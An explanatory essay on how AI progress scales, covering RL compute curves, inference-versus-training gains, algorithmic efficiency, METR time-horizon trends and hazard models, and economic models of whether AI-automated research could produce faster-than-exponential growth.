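R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training. R₀ is the starting value, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. (A and B have different meanings here from those in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.)

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 problems for testing, and the model tried each one 16 times in every test. In total, the experiments used over 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). In the longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results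 up to 45,000.

The ceiling depends on the training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, and repeat runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL compute. Many other choices, such as how to average the loss, mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling.

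Approaching the ceiling can take little compute. In one set of 16,000-hour runs, the best method had a B of about 2. At that value, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times the compute, and each doubling after that cuts the remaining gap to about a quarter. By comparison, halving the reducible loss in pretraining takes about 90 times the compute. More RL on a fixed model and a fixed set of problems therefore soon adds little, and further progress depends on raising the ceiling. Predicting the score after one more doubling is also an easy test for a run close to its ceiling, because the score can't rise much further.

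The ceiling can be hard to locate from the data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler law in which performance rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles, with no ceiling. Both had an average R² above 0.99 over the fitted range. Their forecasts were reliable up to twice that compute in mathematics but more erratic in coding and planning. The plateau usually appears only at a late stage that most RL runs never reach. The simpler law must eventually fail because no success rate can exceed 100%, but that limit does not determine when it will fail or at what level performance will plateau.

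In RL, a model can also improve on the scaling measure without becoming more widely useful. When Khatri and colleagues used small batches, with few problems in each training step, the model kept improving smoothly on the held-back problems used to measure scaling, but its scores on outside benchmarks stagnated. Larger batches avoided this.

### What longer reasoning costs

RL has produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. A developer can improve them by using more compute for RL or by letting them reason for longer, which increases the compute used for inference, the computing done each time a model answers.

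Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compared the gains from RL compute and inference compute using OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Raising the score on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, from 20% to 80% took about 100 times the inference compute. Ord estimates that the same improvement through RL would take about 10,000 times the RL compute. On the o1 chart, a 100-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%. Across o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase raised it from 26% to 88%.

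This factor of 10,000 differs from the factor of four above partly because the two measure different things. Khatri and colleagues tracked the share of the available gain that one method achieved with one model and one set of problems. Ord tracked raw scores on an outside exam across two generations of models. His figures are also approximate, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart.

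Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first because developers had been using so little RL. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining by July 2025. In October 2025, Ord expected that the other leading companies could make perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL without adding much to their total compute. He calculated that matching the gains from a hundredfold increase in pretraining, the usual step between GPT generations, would take a millionfold increase in RL.

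That figure combines two rough conversions, from pretraining to inference and from inference to RL, so it could be far off. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily, but the gains could have come from longer reasoning, better data or larger pretraining runs, so they don't refute Ord's estimate.

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* tries to separate these contributions for one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. It compares the model with the Sonnet released in October 2024, which Ord assumes was its starting point. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, the newer model scored 34 percentage points higher. Only 6 of those points remained when both models used the same number of tokens. The other 28 came from reasoning for up to 30 times as long, which uses extra tokens that customers pay for with every answer. Longer reasoning thus accounted for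 82% of the gain on MATH, and for 63% and 92% on two other benchmarks.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that inference cost can rise simply because tasks are larger, just as larger tasks take a person more hours. On this view, a gain comes from inference scaling only if the AI's cost rises as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. If a new model does better at the same low fraction, AI labour is not becoming less competitive, even if the model uses more tokens.

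### A law in compute is not a trend over time

A scaling law describes how a model's performance changes when a developer adds resources without changing the training method. Methods and data also improve from year to year, so the same amount of compute produces a better model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* accounts for this improvement by replacing the parameter count N and the amount of data D in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the date. A later model is then treated as equivalent to an earlier one with more parameters and more data. Using data from 2012 to 2023, the study found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three a year.

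*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects other estimates close to this one. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculated about 3× a year from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025.

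If costs fall by a factor of three a year, a result that costs $100 million today will cost about $11 million in two years. If they fall by a factor of 60 a year, it will cost about $28,000. The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. MIRI's figure includes improvements in post-training, the stages after pretraining, and measures catch-up, or how cheaply developers can reach a level that someone has already reached. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, since a developer can copy known methods and train on a stronger model's answers.

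Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend on the benchmark and score chosen as the target. If the target is easy, older methods can reach it with a little more compute, so better methods seem to have contributed little. Older methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, which makes better methods seem to account for nearly all the progress.

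Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates the yearly gain at severalfold, and possibly tenfold or more. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks and also found faster gains than earlier studies, though their results were broadly consistent with those studies. Epoch AI suspects that most of the improvement comes from better data rather than new algorithms.

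Ord argues that efficiency gains lower the compute needed without changing the scaling law's exponent, so each further improvement still takes the same multiple of compute. But both explanations of the power law tie the exponent to the data, either to its dimension or to how often different skills appear in it. A large enough change in the training data could therefore change the exponent as well.

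Earlier generations of OpenAI's GPT models each used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Post-training again explains this. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but because of competition it didn't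 have time to run the extra experiments and gather the extra data.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, at which pace it would soon make up a large part of the total budget. Any further increase would then require larger training runs, so Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

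## Is a power law needed for exponential progress?

A power law is neither necessary nor sufficient for exponential progress. We can predict a trend over time from a scaling law only if we also know how fast compute and data grow. If they grow exponentially, a power law makes progress exponential too. But a series of inventions can produce the same trend, and so can a feedback loop in which revenue from better products pays for more research.

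### From a power law to an exponential trend

Suppose a model's error rate ε falls as a power of its training compute C, and compute grows exponentially at rate g:

ε = a·C^(−α), C = C₀·e^(gt)

Substituting the expression for C gives:

ε = a·C₀^(−α)·e^(−αgt)

The error therefore falls exponentially at rate αg. Compute doubles at regular intervals, and each doubling multiplies the error by 2^(−α). If α is 0.5 and compute quadruples every year, the error halves every year.

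If compute instead rises by a fixed amount each year, C is proportional to t, and the same power law makes the error fall only as t^(−α). With α = 0.5, an error rate that takes three years to halve takes another 12 years to halve again, and 48 more to halve a third time. The exponential trend would also end if the error rate could not fall below some floor, such as 0.1% of steps, however much compute the developer used.

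### Wright's law and Moore's law

Manufacturing offers a much longer record of power laws and exponential trends occurring together. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft, proposed that a product's cost falls as a power of cumulative production, the total number of units made so far:

cost = B·X^(−w)

Here X is cumulative production, and B and w are constants. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. In space launch, *From Sputnik to Starship* found that the cost per kilogram fell by 0.34% on average for each 1% increase in the total payload sent up. Each doubling of the total therefore cut the cost by about 21%.

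Moore's law originally described the number of components on a computer chip, but researchers also use the name for any cost that falls exponentially with time, as e^(−mt). Under Wright's law, costs fall with cumulative production rather than with time. Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws are indistinguishable if cumulative production grows exponentially. If it grows at rate g, Wright's law implies that the cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. For example, if the total payload launched doubled every three years, launch costs would fall by about 7.5% a year.

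Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law to the data up to some past year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the values of w were close to m/g, as Sahal's identity predicts. Computer hardware improved faster than products such as beer, but its costs followed the same kind of curve.

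*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. To tell the laws apart, we need cases in which production stops growing at a steady exponential rate. When Nagy and colleagues wrote, solar production was doubling about every three years. If that growth had sped up, Wright's law would have predicted that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law would have predicted that they would keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues' database had too few such cases to show which law was more accurate.

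Sahal's algebra also works in reverse. Any two quantities that change exponentially over the same years form a straight line when plotted against each other on a log-log chart, whether or not one causes the other. METR's time horizons would roughly follow a power law in cumulative solar panel production, even though the two are unrelated. The pretraining scaling laws are better supported, because researchers deliberately varied model size and the amount of data while keeping the training method much the same. A power law that relates time horizon to compute across successive generations of models could be a coincidence of two separate exponential trends.

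### From fewer errors to longer tasks

METR's trend concerns the length of tasks rather than an error rate, so the derivation needs one more link. Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and that any error ruins the task. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to one half gives the 50% task length:

n₅₀ = −ln 2 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

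| Accuracy per step | Error per step | 50% task length |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 1% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 6,931 steps |

The gains in accuracy shrink from 9 percentage points to 0.9 and then 0.09, but each one lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this relationship to argue that benchmarks of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. If the error falls with compute C as C^(−α), the 50% task length grows as C^α, so exponential growth in compute lengthens tasks exponentially.

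Sinha and colleagues also tested how long models can carry out a simple procedure. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to common five-letter words, then supplied words and asked for the running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. In one version, the model had to add up a whole list in a single turn, and the researchers searched for the longest list it got right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. If the errors were independent, those lengths would correspond to accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per word, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in length.

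In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same idea to METR's data, with human working time in place of steps. He assumed that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate λ, meaning the same chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. The chance of completing a task of length t is then e^(−λt), and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life, (ln 2)/λ. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. If λ halves every seven months, the time horizon doubles every seven months at every level of reliability. That matches METR's original finding that the 50% and 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate.

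### Do steps fail independently?

Ord's model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's logistic curve did, with one parameter instead of two. But it predicts that an 80% horizon is about a third as long as a 50% horizon, while in METR's curves it is nearer a fifth. The model fits human results even less well. In METR's tests, people's success rate fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, it would have been well below 1% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%.

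In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), in which the hazard falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On this view, the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

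Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve can't support that conclusion, because it mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one. With equal numbers of both, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. If all the tasks were equally difficult, a constant hazard would bring the two-hour rate down to 25%. The rate stays higher because nearly all the agent's successes are on easy tasks, so the hazard seems to fall even though it is constant within every task.

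Repeated attempts at the same task help distinguish these explanations. If a task of length t has a constant hazard λ, the chance of succeeding on both of two attempts is e^(−2λt), the same as the chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long. The two chances remain equal when averaged over easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at every length. If the hazard falls during a task, two successes are as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long, and if it rises, as likely as one success on a task less than twice as long.

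Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no good evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the leading models, the typical factor was about 1.3 on METR's original suite and 1.4 on TH1.1, which points to a rising hazard. Runs launched together might share a fault and fail together, which would bias the test towards a rising hazard. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the result held for all five leading models on the original suite, but for only three of the five that could be tested on TH1.1. The result disappeared on TH1.1 when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths were measured by timing people, not estimated.

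A factor below two might also mean that long tasks are disproportionately hard for AI, not that an agent becomes more error-prone as it works. METR's data can't distinguish these possibilities because METR doesn't test the same task at several lengths.

Sinha and colleagues could vary the length of their task directly, and found that errors were not independent. When they supplied one word per turn, most models almost always got the first total right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. Models made more errors when their history contained more of them, and this "self-conditioning" affected even very large models, but not the Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Since the leading agents in METR's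 data are also reasoning models, self-conditioning is not an obvious explanation for Zhao's result.

Time horizons can grow exponentially even if errors aren't independent, as long as better models stretch the success curve by a steady factor without changing its shape. Hamilton's shape parameter κ changed little between model generations, and almost all the improvement came from the scale s. The shape matters more for forecasts of highly reliable work. Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Hamilton's curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length implied by METR's logistic curve, and Ord says the data do not show which curve is right.

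### Does compute growth explain METR's trend?

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. For compute alone to explain this, the horizon would have to grow as C^0.74, where C is training compute, since 5^0.74 is about 3.3. The exponent would be 0.86 if compute grew fourfold a year and 0.66 if it grew sixfold.

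The pretraining laws have far smaller exponents. The values of Hoffmann and colleagues give an exponent of 0.154 for reducible loss, and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) estimated an exponent of about 0.1. The table shows how fast tasks would lengthen if the error per step fell in proportion to reducible loss, and the exponents needed to match METR's doubling times.

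| Exponent | Basis | Yearly growth in task length | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* | 1.17× | 4.3 years |
| 0.154 | Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.28× | 2.8 years |
| 0.25 | Classical theory | 1.50× | 1.7 years |
| 0.74 | Required by METR's original trend | 3.3× | 7 months |
| 1.20 | Required by METR's trend from 2023 | 6.9× | 131 days |
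| 1.77 | Required by METR's trend from 2024 | 17× | 89 days |

The pretraining law and the growth of compute imply that task length grows 28% a year, but METR measured more than 200%. Better training methods could explain part of the difference, because they achieve more with each unit of compute. If efficiency triples every year, effective compute grows 15-fold, but with an exponent of 0.154, task length grows only 52%. MIRI's highest estimate, a 60-fold yearly gain in efficiency, gives growth of 140%. To reach the measured 3.3-fold growth, efficiency would have to improve almost 450-fold a year.

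The exponent may be the wrong one, because loss only loosely tracks useful skills and the pretraining law leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add even four numbers in a single turn without writing out its reasoning, whereas DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, handled more than 100. If task length grew with compute at an exponent of 0.154, a 25-fold increase in length would take about a billion times the compute.

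Error correction could have a similar effect. If a model corrects a fraction c of its mistakes, only ε(1 − c) of its steps leave an uncorrected mistake. Raising c from 90% to 95% doubles the task length even if the model makes mistakes at the same rate.

The effect of lower error on the time horizon is also uncertain. If compute reduces the average failure rate on short tasks, then on Hamilton's curve halving that rate multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, instead of 2. With an exponent of 0.154, the horizon then grows 51% a year from compute alone, and about 100% if efficiency also triples. With MIRI's 60-fold efficiency gain, it grows more than fourfold a year, enough to account for METR's original trend. If compute instead reduces the hazard on every task by the same proportion, Zhao's estimates imply that halving the hazard lengthens the horizon only 1.3- or 1.4-fold, which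 widens the gap.

The pretraining law is sufficient only under the most generous of these assumptions. The jump from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 suggests that changes in training method accounted for much of the progress. But a developer can introduce reasoning only once, so a steady trend would require further improvements of similar size.

### A succession of S-curves

A series of new methods can produce an exponential trend even if each one soon stops improving. Suppose each method multiplies performance by a factor F before it levels off, and a new one takes over every T years. After t years there have been t/T methods, and performance has grown by a factor of F^(t/T), which is exponential in t. For example, if a new method arrived every two years and made the longest feasible task ten times as long, the time horizon would double about every seven months. Ge, Bastani and Bastani prove a related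 result for products of S-curves.

This route requires a new technology at regular intervals, each bringing the same proportional gain. It doesn't require a power law in compute, or even growing inputs, if later inventions are no harder to make than earlier ones. The trend would slow if the gains shrank from tenfold to fivefold, or if the gap between inventions grew from two years to four.

Computer chips may have developed in this way. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, measured the transistors per square millimetre on the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel made each year from 1959 to 2013. They identified six waves. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. A tenfold rise every nine years means doubling every 33 months, the same doubling time they found by fitting a plain exponential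 to the data from 1973 onwards.

They linked the waves to inventions such as the planar transistor of 1959, the silicon gate used in Intel's first microprocessors, and lithography with deep-ultraviolet lasers. On a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters, six S-curves scored better than two, and two scored better than a pair of exponentials. But the evidence for exactly six waves is limited, because there is at most one observation a year and they chose starting values by looking for bursts followed by pauses.

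Burg and Ausubel also note that each wave required exponentially growing investment in research. In that case, the S-curves add up to a power law between density and total research spending. For example, if each wave increases density tenfold and costs twice as much as the one before, density rises about tenfold whenever total spending doubles, which is a power law with an exponent of about 3.3. This power law summarises the inventions without explaining them, and would hold only as long as new ones kept arriving at those costs.

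### Feedback from output to inputs

Progress can also generate its own inputs. If better technology brings in more money, and that money pays for further improvement, the rate of progress may be proportional to the level already reached, which makes progress exponential. Spending and performance then both grow exponentially, so they follow a power law when plotted against each other, but the feedback loop causes the growth in both.

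*FTT:Power* (2012), a model of the world's electricity sector, includes a loop of this kind. As manufacturers gain experience with a technology, its cost falls and they sell more of it, which gives them more experience. Beyond a certain point, sales grow rapidly without further subsidy. In the model, the technology spreads along an S-curve because its market share can't exceed 100%.

AI companies have a similar loop. According to Epoch AI, rapid growth in revenue and funding has allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to increase their compute faster than the world as a whole. This helps explain why compute has grown exponentially, which was an assumption in the power-law derivation. Another loop may arise as AI systems take over more of the research. Such a loop could produce steady exponential growth, fade or accelerate, depending on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

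### When inputs stop growing exponentially

Two sources of growth in training compute could soon weaken. Developers have lengthened their training runs by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects the leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Growth in the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has already slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

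The table shows how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon if the horizon depended only on compute, with the exponent of 0.74 needed to match METR's original trend. In the fourth column, compute rises each year by the same amount as in the first year of fivefold growth. All horizons start at 1.

| Years from now | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 2.5× a year | Compute rises by a fixed amount | Compute stays constant |
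|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 35 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 380 | 29 | 9.5 | 1 |

Progress remains exponential with 2.5-fold growth, but the doubling time lengthens from seven months to about a year. If the yearly additions are fixed instead, progress is no longer exponential, even though the power law still holds exactly.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) forecasts the time horizon from OpenAI's spending projections. It divides the time horizon's past exponential growth rate by that of compute and assumes that the ratio will stay the same. The expected slowdown in compute growth delays long tasks and highly reliable work the most, because models reach those milestones later, so more of the time before them falls in the slow period.

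Sahal's identity is a reason for caution here, because any two exponential trends yield such a ratio, even if something else drives the progress. The forecast also doesn't account for methods that keep improving without more compute. If efficiency had been tripling each year and continued to do so after compute stopped growing, METR's original trend would imply an exponent of 0.44 for effective compute, and the time horizon would still double about every 17 months. But developers test new methods by running experiments, so a shortage of compute could slow efficiency gains too.

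When progress comes from a succession of S-curves, whether it can stay exponential depends on the cost of each invention. If each invention costs no more than the last, a constant research budget can sustain exponential progress. If each costs twice as much as the last, it also takes twice as long to fund on a constant budget, and progress eventually falls behind any exponential. Burg and Ausubel found that the shrinking of transistors had slowed markedly since 2000. They speculate that transistor density could level off after one or two more waves.

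A feedback loop can sustain growth only while more money can buy more inputs. Anthropic and OpenAI can still increase their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it, but Epoch AI expects the leading companies may hold a much larger share within a few years. Their compute growth would then depend more directly on chip production. To keep up the earlier pace, the industry would have to expand production faster, and its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

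## When does AI research done by AI make growth faster than exponential?

When AI systems do AI research, better AI leads to better research, which leads to better AI. Progress can still slow down, even when AI does all the research, if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, but the loop alone doesn't guarantee one.

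### The growth exponent

The simplest model of the loop is:

dA/dt = k·A^r

Suppose capability, A, grows according to dA/dt = k·A^r, where k sets the initial speed and r is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k·A^(r−1). If r is 1, this rate stays at k and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the rate climbs as A rises, so growth is faster than exponential. If r is below 1, the rate falls as A rises, and growth is slower than exponential.

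In this example, A starts at 1 and k is 0.693 a year, so A doubles every year when r is 1.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 32 | 367 |
| 7 | 30 | 128 | over 40 million |

For any r other than 1, the solution is:

A(t) = [1 − (r − 1)kt]^(−1/(r−1))

If r is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/((r − 1)k), and A becomes infinite. For r = 1.2, this happens after 7.2 years. The first doubling takes about 11 months, and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before. For r = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

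The three cases differ by only about 5% to 10% after one year, so it is hard to estimate r from a short run of data, even though r determines how growth continues.

### Where the exponent comes from

Economists have a standard model of research in which ideas get harder to find. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 as part of what economists call semi-endogenous growth theory:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

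A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises their total output by only 62%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same number of researchers achieves half the percentage growth once technology reaches four times its earlier level.

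With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, so progress is slower than exponential. Steady exponential progress requires a growing workforce. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, technology's growth rate converges to λn/β.

Automation changes this, because better software also enlarges the workforce. Suppose AI can do all of the research as well as people can, and let A be the efficiency of AI software. When each AI researcher needs half as much compute, a developer can run twice as many on the same chips. The number of researchers is then L = C·A, where C is the compute available to run them. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

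dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the simple growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β, which means the extra researchers more than make up for the increasing difficulty. With λ = 0.7, a β of 0.5 gives r = 1.2 and a β of 0.9 gives r = 0.8.

Because A stands for efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. Ord suggests in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the equation is therefore something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

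### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate the strength of the loop. They also use the letter r, but theirs is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research done so far doubles. In Jones's notation this is λ/β, the returns to research. Its threshold is also 1, because λ/β exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. Away from the threshold, the two quantities differ. Returns of 2 imply a growth exponent of 1.4 if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, but 1.2 if λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2.

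Suppose an AI system writes one research paper a month, and its first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two systems. If each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, every doubling takes two months and growth is exactly exponential. If each takes three times as many, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the model reaches a singularity after eight months.

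Researchers can estimate λ/β before AI automates anything by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Epoch AI did this for several fields, measuring effort in image recognition by the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson added a rough estimate for algorithms in general.

| Field | Software doublings per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
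| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image-recognition estimate has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, which includes the threshold. The estimate in the bottom row is the roughest, because it simply divides a typical improvement of 28% a year on large problems by growth of about 7% a year in the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates.

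Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is 1 to 4. They adjust the image-recognition figure upward because better training methods combine with better post-training, and because measures of efficiency miss new capabilities. They think each could as much as double the estimate, but both adjustments are judgements. If hardware stays fixed, they lower the range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more compute for experiments every year.

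Progress could be fast for a while even below the threshold. If returns are 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in ten months. If returns are 3 and the first doubling still takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Can a shortage of compute stop the loop?

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this constraint with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute in research. The table uses their production function with equal weight on labour and compute, and assumes that compute stays fixed while AI labour grows 100-fold.

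| σ | Research effort multiplied by | Upper limit, however much labour is added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 30 | none |

If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter, because only labour's share of λ counts. If σ is below 1, the supply of compute caps research effort, so an explosion would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

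Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. As chips became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that could easily replace researchers with chips should have shifted heavily towards chips. Using 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they found a σ of 2.58, well above the threshold.

They then assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the leading models, not on raw compute. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. With this assumption, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

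The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used one third as much compute for research as for training each year. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't affect σ if the ratio was off by the same factor throughout, but it would if the true ratio changed over the decade. The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, about one standard error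 below the threshold.

Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of compute. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers might also catch bugs before a run starts, stop runs as soon as the result is clear, and work on methods such as prompting that need little compute.

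In Whitfill and Wu's second model, some of these gains help only once. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run 1,000 times as many, but the number then stops growing. More efficient algorithms don't help if developers use the freed compute to train more powerful models, because the experiments must grow to match. Compute remains a bottleneck for the loop unless researchers keep learning more from the same amount of it.

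### Why a singularity needs ever-shorter generations

In the equation dA/dt = k·A^r, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this is a result of using a power of A. Ord starts from a more general equation, dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. Near a given level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the time needed to reach infinity:

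t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

A singularity occurs only if this total is finite. For k·A^r, it is finite only when r is above 1.

For f(A) = A·log A, growth is faster than exponential, but A remains finite at every date. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A itself grows doubly exponentially. If log A starts at 1, A passes a million after 2.6 units of time and 10^100 after 5.4. An equation like this could arise if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Ord considers this possible but a narrow case, since duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily change the equation.

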